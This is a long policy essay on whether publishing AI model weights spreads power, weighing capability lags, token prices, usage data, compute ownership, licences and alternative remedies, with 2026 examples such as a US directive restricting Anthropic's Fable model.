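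Controlling a capable model isn't enough to make someone powerful. It also takes money, hardware and legal authority. Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world on 12 June, but they gave it no protection against a Commerce Department directive. Supporters of open weights can reply that they are worried about much more capable AI, which might be able to replace the people a government depends on. They can also say the directive shows that the real power lies with a state that controls the companies. That seems right, but it would make governments at least as much of a threat as the labs.

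Some supporters of open weights also think the dangers of AI are overblown, which is hard to reconcile with this premise if they hold both views strongly. In an essay from about 2024, Chatham House called concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI while describing most fears about the technology as uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated. If AI is too weak to help a terrorist much, it probably won't help a chief executive take over a country either. Supporters could still worry about high prices and about who decides what models say, but those are more ordinary problems, and antitrust regulators already deal with some of them.

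The more dangerous closed labs say their models are, the more they need to explain why anyone should trust them with sole control. If a model is powerful enough to threaten society, the few people with full access to it have a great deal of power over everyone else, as Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023).

### Will only a few people control it?

The simplest reason to expect power over AI to concentrate is the full cost of training a new frontier model, which Konwinski puts in the billions of dollars. Another reason, suggested by the hidden limits on Fable, is that a leading developer can use its best model for its own research while denying that help to others. If this lets it do 18 months of research in a year while its competitors do 12, its lead grows by six months of work every year, and faster if each new model speeds up the research more.

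Competitors have AI models too, though, so the leader may not gain that much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell closed models of similar ability. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them. In 2024 Chatham House warned that people might end up with a single corporate provider. That hasn't happened, but developers were releasing capable open-weight models the whole time, so it is hard to say what would have happened without them.

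Whether the closed labs count as "a few" depends on the kind of power. Three companies may be enough for a competitive market, but all three are American, so a single government can put pressure on all of them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in June the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would no longer have depended on Anthropic's decisions, but would still have depended on the US government's.

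Widespread use doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic said it had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, yet they all lost access to it on the same evening. This premise looks fairly strong for political power and power over users, but it is weaker for market power, at least while several closed labs compete.

### Supporters of the argument since 2015

People have defended open AI for four main reasons related to power: to promote competition, to put political checks on whoever controls the technology, to have models reflect many different values, and to guard against a company or government later deciding who gets to use AI.

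OpenAI was concerned about such a gatekeeper when it started as a non-profit in December 2015. Its founding statement, *Introducing OpenAI*, argued that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It also called for a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests when human-level AI came within reach. The founders encouraged researchers to publish their papers and code, but they didn't promise to publish weights. According to Chatham House, OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and that it would find safe ways to share access instead. This reversal illustrates why someone might prefer a downloaded copy to a company's promise.

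By 2023 the debate had moved to regulation. Howard argued that licensing AI models would concentrate power and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. That October, Mozilla published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* with many researchers and companies. The signatories accepted that bad actors could misuse open models, but they thought public scrutiny made technology safer and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. They mostly asked for political checks but also wanted to make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

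Yann LeCun, who signed the statement and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put more weight on diversity of values. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants and argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control all of those assistants, for much the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. If the underlying models are open, people can adapt them to their own languages, cultures and politics.

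Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a more commercial case in July 2024, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open models would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies, but he also described his frustration with Apple, whose rules limit what Meta can build for iPhones. He didn't want another company to have that control over Meta's AI. He acknowledged that publishing weights cost Meta relatively little because it didn't make its money selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

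After the dispute over Fable in June 2026, Lambert argued for a strong open ecosystem because he expected governments to want AI either open or under their own control. In response to the same events, Konwinski instead called for a "research commons" with enough public money, donations and computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He explicitly rejected "openness at all costs". He therefore shares the fear of concentrated power but does not think every developer should publish its weights.

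The July letter argues for open weights mostly on grounds of competition. It says they create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and applications as well as among model developers, and warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. It says little about coups or political abuse, perhaps because signatories as different as Palantir and Mozilla could agree more easily on competition.

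| Supporter | Main reason | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Insurance against a gatekeeper | Plural values |
| Howard, 2023 | Political checks | |
| Mozilla's joint statement, 2023 | Political checks | Competition |
| LeCun, 2023–24 | Plural values | Political checks |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Competition | Insurance against a gatekeeper |
| Interconnects (Lambert), 2026 | Insurance against a gatekeeper | Political checks |
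| Konwinski, 2026 | Political checks | Competition |
| Microsoft's letter, 2026 | Competition | Insurance against a gatekeeper |

These reasons can lead to different policies. Someone who only wants low prices could be satisfied with several competing closed labs, but someone who wants insurance needs a copy of the weights that nobody can take away. That copy must still be useful if a gatekeeper appears, so an old model may not be much insurance.

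### A lab that controls everything and never abuses it

Suppose that one lab controls all advanced AI and will never abuse its position. It will always charge fair prices, never cut anyone off unfairly, let every community adapt the models to its own values, and refuse to help anyone seize power. Would there still be a reason to want its weights published?

In this example, an argument from consequences no longer supports publishing the weights. The expected harm from abuse is its probability, *p*, multiplied by the amount of harm it would do, *H*. Since *p* is assumed to be zero, the expected harm is also zero. Publishing the weights would prevent no abuse and might help a criminal.

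The argument from domination applies even if the lab behaves well. Everyone still depends on the lab's goodwill, as slaves depend on their master's, and could do nothing if the lab changed its mind. On Pettit's view, they are therefore not free, even though the lab's good behaviour makes their lives better.

Some philosophers doubt that this is a separate objection. They think "domination" is an obscure way of saying that people want to be secure against interference, and by assumption the lab's users are completely secure. Pettit replies that it matters how people are made secure. A kinder master may be less likely to interfere, but republicans want him to have less power to interfere. People who object to the kindly master even when he is certain to stay kind will probably agree with Pettit. Others may think the example seems bad only because we know that real masters can't be trusted.

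Supporters who care only about consequences still have reason to worry, because nobody can know that a lab will always behave well. Leaders retire, companies change owners, and governments put pressure on them. If the chance that a lab starts to abuse its power is 2% a year, the chance that it does so within 30 years is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. The two arguments therefore usually support the same conclusion. However, a long record of good behaviour should lower someone's estimate of the risk, but it won't satisfy a person who objects to domination and wants the people subject to the lab's power to have some control over it.

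That control doesn't have to come from open weights. If courts could overrule the lab, and elected representatives could replace its managers or break it up, AI would be just as concentrated in one organisation, but the lab's power over everyone else would be much less arbitrary. Republicans have traditionally relied on such laws and institutions, because without law people are at the mercy of whoever is stronger. Publishing the weights would weaken the lab's power over its users, but it could also give a hostile neighbour the means to break into their computers, so even someone who cares only about preventing domination would have to compare the two threats.

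Non-domination is also only one good among several. Laws on children's rights have rightly reduced parents' power over their children, but few people would want to remove it completely. Someone could likewise accept that a closed lab dominates its users to some extent and still prefer that to letting anyone download a model that helps make a biological weapon.

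## What open weights change: the capability lag, prices and use

The third premise of the anti-concentration argument is that publishing weights spreads power. This is partly measurable, because it requires published models to be nearly as good as closed ones, or at least good enough to limit what closed labs charge. It also requires that people use the published models and that developers keep publishing new ones.

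### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This standard is generous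 to open-weight models, and the average lag rises to six months when Epoch AI requires the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

In September, Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months by fitting trends to data from METR. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and would presumably like the lag to be short, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

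*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release day understates the usual lag.

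It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in its title. But the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka's figure from a related index was still about three months.

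Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more impressed by the trend. They divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. Matching the first model trained to reason at length before answering took 8.5 months. Matching the two closed models that began the current era of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, took 4.8 and 6 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era. However, the closed labs are also moving on to new models faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have released one every 51 days on average in the current era, so they would have released about three more in those 4.8 months.

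### What a four-month lag means

A lag in months says little about the difference in ability unless the speed of progress is also known. Suppose the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open-weight models follow *L* months behind. Closed models can then complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

Mozilla's figures are 4.4 months for *L* and 5.5 months for *d*, which gives a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If the best closed model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model can do the same with tasks of about seven hours. If *d* halved and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be about 3, and the open-weight model would manage only four-hour tasks. A constant lag is therefore less reassuring if AI progress suddenly accelerates, because open-weight models could stay the same number of months behind and still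 fall further behind in ability.

Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems optimistic, because Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has gone up. A leader is also harder to overtake than to follow, because followers can use its leaked methods and distill its outputs.

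The lag varies a lot between tasks. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 started at the top of a ranking for building websites and nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at command-line tasks. On professional knowledge work it was 92 points behind Fable 5 on the Elo rating scale, which means that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Open-weight models are also weaker at finding several facts in a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

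Published scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

Skill at cyberattack matters more for political and military power than skill at building websites. Britain's AI Security Institute tested open models' cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier.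 The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

AISI warned that this apparently rapid progress didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this area than the strongest closed US models. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, reported that lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

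All these comparisons use released closed models, but a lab has a model for months before customers do, and it may never release its best one. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in 2023. They suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it had the model for 114 days before it released Fable. Adding 114 days to Mozilla's lag gives about eight months, which raises the factor from 1.74 to about 2.8.

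Open-weight developers also hold models back before release, but outsiders can't use those models either. Unreleased models don't matter to a customer choosing between products, but they do matter to someone who fears that a small group will have exclusive access to powerful AI. For that concern, the relevant gap is between the best model inside the lab and the best one outsiders can get, and it is probably a good deal longer than four months.

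The lag is longer still for people who want to run a model on their own computer. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year.

### How open weights limit prices

An open-weight model can restrain a closed lab even if few of the lab's customers switch to it. Any firm with the hardware can host the model, and the hosts compete with each other, so its price should stay near the cost of running it. *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares this with generic medicines, which push down the price of the original drug and leave its maker to earn its money from newer treatments. The most that a closed lab can charge a buyer is therefore

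cost of running the open-weight model + value to the buyer of the closed model's better quality

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In early August 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens it read and $50 per million it wrote (Park, 2026, *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*). Reading a million tokens and writing 100,000 would therefore have cost $15. Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price, or about $4.50 for the same job. Fable 5 is worth buying for that job only if its better quality is worth the extra $10.50 or so.

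Suppose Fable does the job properly 90% of the time and the open-weight model 80% (both figures are invented). The extra 10 percentage points are worth a tenth of the value of success, so the limit depends on what the work is worth.

| Value of a successful job | Most the closed lab can charge | Better choice at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $9.50 | Open-weight model |
| $100 | $14.50 | Open-weight model |
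| $200 | $24.50 | Fable 5 |
| $1,000 | $104.50 | Fable 5 |

With these numbers, buyers should choose Fable for any job worth more than $105. If the open-weight model couldn't do the job at all, it wouldn't limit Fable's price, and a buyer would pay up to $900 for a 90% chance of a result worth $1,000 unless another closed lab offered a better deal. Open weights therefore protect buyers well on routine work, but not on work that only the newest closed models can do.

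On tasks in AISI's tests that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at list prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A buyer with only tasks like these would have little reason to pay Anthropic's price, but real buyers have a mixture of tasks and don't know in advance which ones the cheaper model will fail. They may also pay for reliable service and for legal guarantees that their data will stay confidential.

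The limit that open-weight models put on closed labs' prices can rise as well as fall. Mozilla reports that on 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first such rise for an open-weight model. If DeepSeek wanted a bigger profit, other hosts could undercut it with the same weights. If it raised prices because computing power had become scarce, other hosts would face the same shortage, and closed labs could charge more too.

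Vercel runs a gateway that gives software developers access to many models, and its sales show how buyers respond to price. In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back their use of it, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). The most common replacement was Opus 5, another closed Anthropic model that costs about half as much per token. Anthropic kept 64% of all spending on the gateway.

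Open-weight competition may have been one reason Anthropic offered a good model at half the price. Competition from OpenAI and Google could also explain it, and these figures can't separate the two. Measuring the effect of open weights would require comparing what closed labs charged for the same quality before and after a strong open-weight model appeared.

OpenAI was able to charge more at the top of the market. GPT-6 Astra joined Vercel's gateway in September at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, and two days later it accounted for a third of the spending on OpenAI's models. The technology analyst Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. That is probably right for routine work, but Astra's buyers evidently thought no open-weight model was a good enough substitute.

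### Who uses open-weight models

The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to models from dozens of developers. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models processed 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. These shares imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

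Vercel's figures are similar. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, when they received only 14% of the spending. By October their share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). This is roughly what the price limit predicts, since buyers send large amounts of routine work to cheap models and keep paying for closed ones when mistakes would be serious.

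Token shares also exaggerate how many people use open-weight models. In November, AI agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests. Agents send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so their average request in October was about 24 times as long as a human user's. A company that moves one busy agent to DeepSeek can add more to DeepSeek's token count than thousands of people asking it questions.

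OpenRouter acknowledges that it covers only part of the market. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the developers' own apps, and companies that buy directly from a closed lab. People who choose a service for comparing models are probably also more willing than most to switch. These omissions make open-weight models look more popular than they are.

But OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own machines or buy directly from a host. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, said it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customised for its clients. OpenRouter's total was about 36 trillion a day in its busiest reported week. Lambert calls all the measurements of open-weight adoption "incredibly imprecise" and hasn't seen large cloud companies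 such as Amazon and Microsoft publish a breakdown.

In Mozilla's survey, which counts developers rather than tokens, 79% of those who used AI models used open ones, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach real users. Mozilla attributes this gap to poor tools for running the models rather than to the models themselves. Only 17% of developers named weak performance as a problem, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure.

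These figures show that open weights have given software developers a real alternative. They show much less about an AI company's power over what the public reads, because people who ask a chatbot about history or elections mostly use the company's own app. A published model makes little difference to them unless someone builds a product on it that they prefer.

### Will developers keep publishing?

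The price limit and the alternative both depend on new releases, and few companies make the best open-weight models. In August, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of them. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that in the week to 22 November, two DeepSeek models ranked first and second and Chinese models processed just over half of all tokens. By Raschka's figures, an American company that wants to avoid both the closed labs and Chinese models has to accept a lag about three months longer.

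Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open weights, but on 8 April 2026 it released its first closed model, Muse Spark. In October it released a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience observes that Meta now has a model to sell and another to give away. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run on two powerful desktop computers. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far.

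Google and OpenAI have also published some models while keeping their strongest ones closed. A company like this has a commercial reason to keep its free model from replacing the one it sells. Its releases can still lower prices and help researchers, but the company decides how far behind the public will be. The lag can disappear only if a frontier developer publishes its best model.

*Open weights are quietly closing up*, which appeared before Meta's October release, warns that other suppliers are also retreating from open weights. Alibaba has increasingly offered new models first, or only, through its own service, and Moonshot and the French company Mistral have added conditions to their licences. Training is expensive and these companies need revenue, but Mozilla estimated in July that open models handled about a third of AI usage and received only 4% of the revenue. Competition between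 hosts keeps prices low, which also makes it hard for the original developer to recover its costs.

AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* is more optimistic. It says six major labs in three countries publish competitive models, and argues that Meta's move in April did little damage because five others remained. DeepSeek has made its licence more permissive. Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so losing access to Nvidia's chips wouldn't necessarily stop every Chinese developer. Amazon has since become another American supplier, releasing the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

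Six suppliers of open weights are safer than one if they would stop publishing for different reasons. But two of the six, Google and OpenAI, could stop without giving up their main business. Like the leading closed labs in the United States, the Chinese developers all answer to one government, which could tell them to keep their weights private. The supply looks secure if any one company stops publishing, but much less so if the Chinese government changes its policy.

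Slower releases would also weaken the safeguard. Suppose every model Moonshot publishes is 64 days behind the frontier when it is released, as K3.1 Pro was, and nobody else publishes a better open model. The average lag would be about five months if Moonshot released a model every six months, and about eight months if it released one every year.

If developers stopped publishing weights, people would keep the models they had already downloaded. A model that diagnoses leaf disease would still work, and hosts could still offer routine work at low prices. But if no open model improved on K3.1 Pro for another year, the lag would pass 15 months. If Mozilla's doubling time held, closed models could by then complete tasks more than six times as long as open models could, and their developers would compete only with each other on the price of that work.

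## What open weights leave concentrated, and other remedies

Even with a steady supply of good published models, people would need other resources to have power over AI. Running a model takes chips and electricity. Building the next one also takes data, skilled workers and far more chips, and the easiest way to reach the public is through apps that people already use. If the same few firms control all of these, publishing weights may spread much less power than supporters of the anti-concentration argument assume.

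The 2023 preprint *Open (For Business)*, by Widder, Whittaker and West, accepts that outsiders can examine, reuse and extend a well-documented open model. But it argues that openness alone does not bring democratic access or meaningful competition, because only a few large companies can build and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2024.

### Compute, data, labour and distribution

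Computing power, or compute, is the most obvious bottleneck. Publishing a model spares others the cost of training it, but they still have to pay to run it. Widder and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running ChatGPT took more compute every week than OpenAI used to train the model behind it. Software can also tie developers to one chip supplier. Most trained their models with CUDA, which works only on Nvidia's processors.

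Data seems easier to share. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but turning it into good training material takes a lot of labour. The volunteers who built the language model BLOOM combined 498 datasets and removed spam and other noise partly by hand. Developers also need people to label examples, and the best-known labelling platforms are commercial and pay their workers little.

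Companies with popular products have a distribution advantage over a start-up that downloads an equally good model, because the start-up still has to find users. When Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products. Meta could do without outside distributors because so many people already use its apps.

Large firms can profit from openness. Google published TensorFlow and Meta published PyTorch, both free toolkits for building AI models. Google designed TensorFlow to work well with its own chips, which it rents out through its cloud business, so developers who learn TensorFlow become likely customers. Meta can easily add outside research to its products if the researchers used PyTorch. Both companies also benefit from volunteers' improvements to the toolkits.

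Widder and colleagues started their paper after noticing that the big technology companies that open-source AI was supposed to challenge were lobbying the loudest to exempt it from regulation. The July 2026 letter fits this pattern, since Nvidia and Microsoft were among its first signatories. Their support suggests that they don't expect open weights to threaten their chip and cloud businesses, but it isn't much evidence about whether open weights threaten OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models.

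### What has changed since 2024

In *Competition, Innovation, and Research* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, called the effect of open weights on competition uncertain. NTIA expected little change among developers of the most advanced models, because few organisations had enough compute, but more competition among companies building products on those models. It also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was if a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled workers.

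The forecast about products has held up well, judging by how much work software developers now send to open-weight models. The forecast about the most advanced models looks too cautious, because open-weight models now trail closed ones by only a few months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that K3 scored 91.2 to Fable 5's 88.0 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and 81.2 to Fable 5's 86.6 on FrontierSWE, a hard software test.

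Ownership of compute has become more concentrated, however. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China also has only three of the 60 largest AI data centres, counting some still under construction, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

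The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best models. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor. The information on owners comes partly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
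|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

These estimates are uncertain, and the figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. But the table shows that two of the leading closed labs rent compute. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, which sells a competing model. Even if every lab published its weights, Google would still own about a quarter of the hardware for running them.

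The Chinese developers are the best evidence against Widder and colleagues. They have a small share of the world's chips, yet they publish most of the strongest open-weight models. A company can therefore stay within a few months of the frontier while owning far less compute than Google. It still needs access to some, and Moonshot reportedly expects much slower releases if it loses access to American chips in overseas data centres.

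Other companies could also host open-weight models on the compute that the leading labs don't use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute was 10–15% at the end of 2025, and that the five labs in the table probably used less than half between them. The labs' combined share may grow within a few years.

The world's capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that it grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. But demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). When chips are scarce, their owners can choose which customers to serve.

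### One copy or a million agents

At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. Just holding them would require 35 H100 processors, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes further memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot publishes K3 at about 4 bits per weight, which loses some precision but nearly halves the hardware needed. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October, is smaller.

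| Model | Storage | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 8 bits per weight | 2,800 GB | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | As published | 1,560 GB | 20 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4 bits per weight | 408 GB | 6 |

K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token. Its designers divided most of the model into 896 parts, called experts, and each token passes through 16 of these and two more that all tokens share. This greatly reduces computation, but the whole model has to stay in memory because the next token may use different experts.

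A small office could run Muse Spark Open. Apple says that four Macs can run it at more than 36 tokens a second, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). That is several times faster than most people read. A clinic or law firm with this equipment would have a capable model that no supplier could change or withdraw, and could keep its clients' documents on its own machines.

Running a million agents, however, could require more than a billion dollars' worth of processors. Suppose a server with eight H100s can run 100 agents at once on Muse Spark Open. The 100 is invented, and the real number would depend heavily on the work. A million agents would then need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 processors. NTIA cited $20,000 as a modest price for one H100 in 2024, so the processors alone would cost $1.6 billion. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI could run nearly 22 million agents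 on the compute it used at the end of 2025.

The office and OpenAI could have identical weights and still have very unequal power. The office's copy protects it from a supplier that raises prices or cuts it off, but doesn't let it keep up with an organisation that runs millions of agents on AI research or cyberattacks. Open weights can therefore limit power over users much more than they limit political and military power, where the number of agents may matter as much as their quality.

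### Moving from one host to another

Most people don't need their own chips, because they can rent access from a host. If several hosts offer the same weights, a customer who dislikes one can switch to another and keep the same model. But someone who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI gets a different model and has to check whether everything still works. Being able to switch hosts is probably the best reply to Widder and colleagues, because it means publishing weights can reduce a supplier's power even when few people own hardware.

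Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released its weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The matching prices might mean that Moonshot's price was already close to the cost of running the model, or that the other hosts saw no need to undercut it, but first-day prices aren't enough to tell which.

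The licence gives Moonshot AI some control over its competitors, though. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The limit applies to total revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. The technology blog Interconnected called the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

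Moonshot can therefore keep most large hosts from legally selling K3 by declining to sign an agreement with them. It can't legally stop a hospital from running the model for its own staff, because the licence exempts internal use. Very small hosts don't need an agreement either, but they may not have the processors to serve many customers. Some other open-weight models have more permissive licences, so their users can move between hosts more easily.

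The large cloud companies also have some choice over which models they offer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon currently host open-weight models alongside closed ones. In comments that NTIA cites, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups warned that nothing required the companies to do so, and that a cloud company might favour its own models. Microsoft had a commercial reason for agreeing in 2023 to offer one of Meta's open models, despite its investment in OpenAI. Its spokesperson said that giving developers a choice of models would help make Microsoft the leading cloud for AI work.

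Moving to another host doesn't reduce the model developer's influence over the model's answers. NTIA pointed out that a single very popular open-weight model could make AI products more alike. If thousands of companies build on the same DeepSeek model, its training will shape the answers all their products give. Each company can retrain its copy, but many won't notice a bias or won't want to pay to remove it.

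### Are other remedies as dependable?

The anti-concentration argument also needs its last premise, that no other remedy is as dependable as open weights. The main alternatives address different kinds of power, and different people could withdraw them.

| Remedy | Power it reaches best | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Power over users | Nobody, for copies people already have; the developer can keep later models closed |
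| Research commons | Labs' power over researchers | Its funders and anyone who rents it chips |
| Publicly funded models | Power over users and over answers | The government that pays, but only for later versions |
| Antimonopoly rules | Market power, including over compute | Legislatures, regulators and courts |
| Supervised access to closed models | Hidden control of a model, including secret loyalties | The lab, unless the law requires access |

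Konwinski's research commons would draw on companies, public money and donors to give independent scientists access to state-of-the-art models. They could then criticise a lab without fearing for their work. Scientists and engineers resolved to build the commons at a meeting in June 2026, but Konwinski gives no budget or starting date.

Konwinski's historical example is the internet, whose early designers kept the basic protocols open, so entrepreneurs could build on them without a telephone company's permission. That is a good argument for shared infrastructure, but the internet also shows the limits of openness. NTIA observed that a few companies came to dominate the technology industry while open-source software was widely used.

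Money is the main problem. In January 2023, planners of an American public resource for AI research asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the whole six-year request in less than four weeks. Konwinski admits that a commons couldn't match the largest labs' budgets but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards ideas the labs overlook.

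A commons might also depend on the companies it was meant to balance. Widder and colleagues note that publicly funded computing usually means a contract with a large cloud company. They describe France's Jean Zay supercomputer, where the BLOOM model was trained, as a rare exception. A government that wants an independent commons should probably buy the machines as well as pay the researchers.

Publicly funded models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, can also have open weights. A public consortium doesn't need to recover its costs from customers, so it has less reason than a company to close its next model. Outsiders can also use the data and code that Apertus' developers released to check how training may have shaped its answers. These checks matter more when a government is paying, because governments have political reasons to influence what a model says.

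A later government that cuts the funding still can't recall the copies. Public models therefore share the main advantage of other open weights and have a more accountable publisher. But they are unlikely to match the best commercial models unless their funding grows a great deal, so they offer the most protection for work that doesn't need the newest abilities.

Law can regulate the owners of the chips directly. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Consumers see many competing applications, but a few companies control the layers underneath, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman consider open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition.

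They want governments to regulate AI companies much as they regulate railways and utilities, instead of suing them under antitrust law after the harm has happened. Their proposals include structural separation, which generally bars a company from owning businesses at two levels of a supply chain; non-discrimination rules, which generally require a supplier to serve all customers on similar terms; and public alternatives to private services. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the industry's structure changes much more slowly than the models do.

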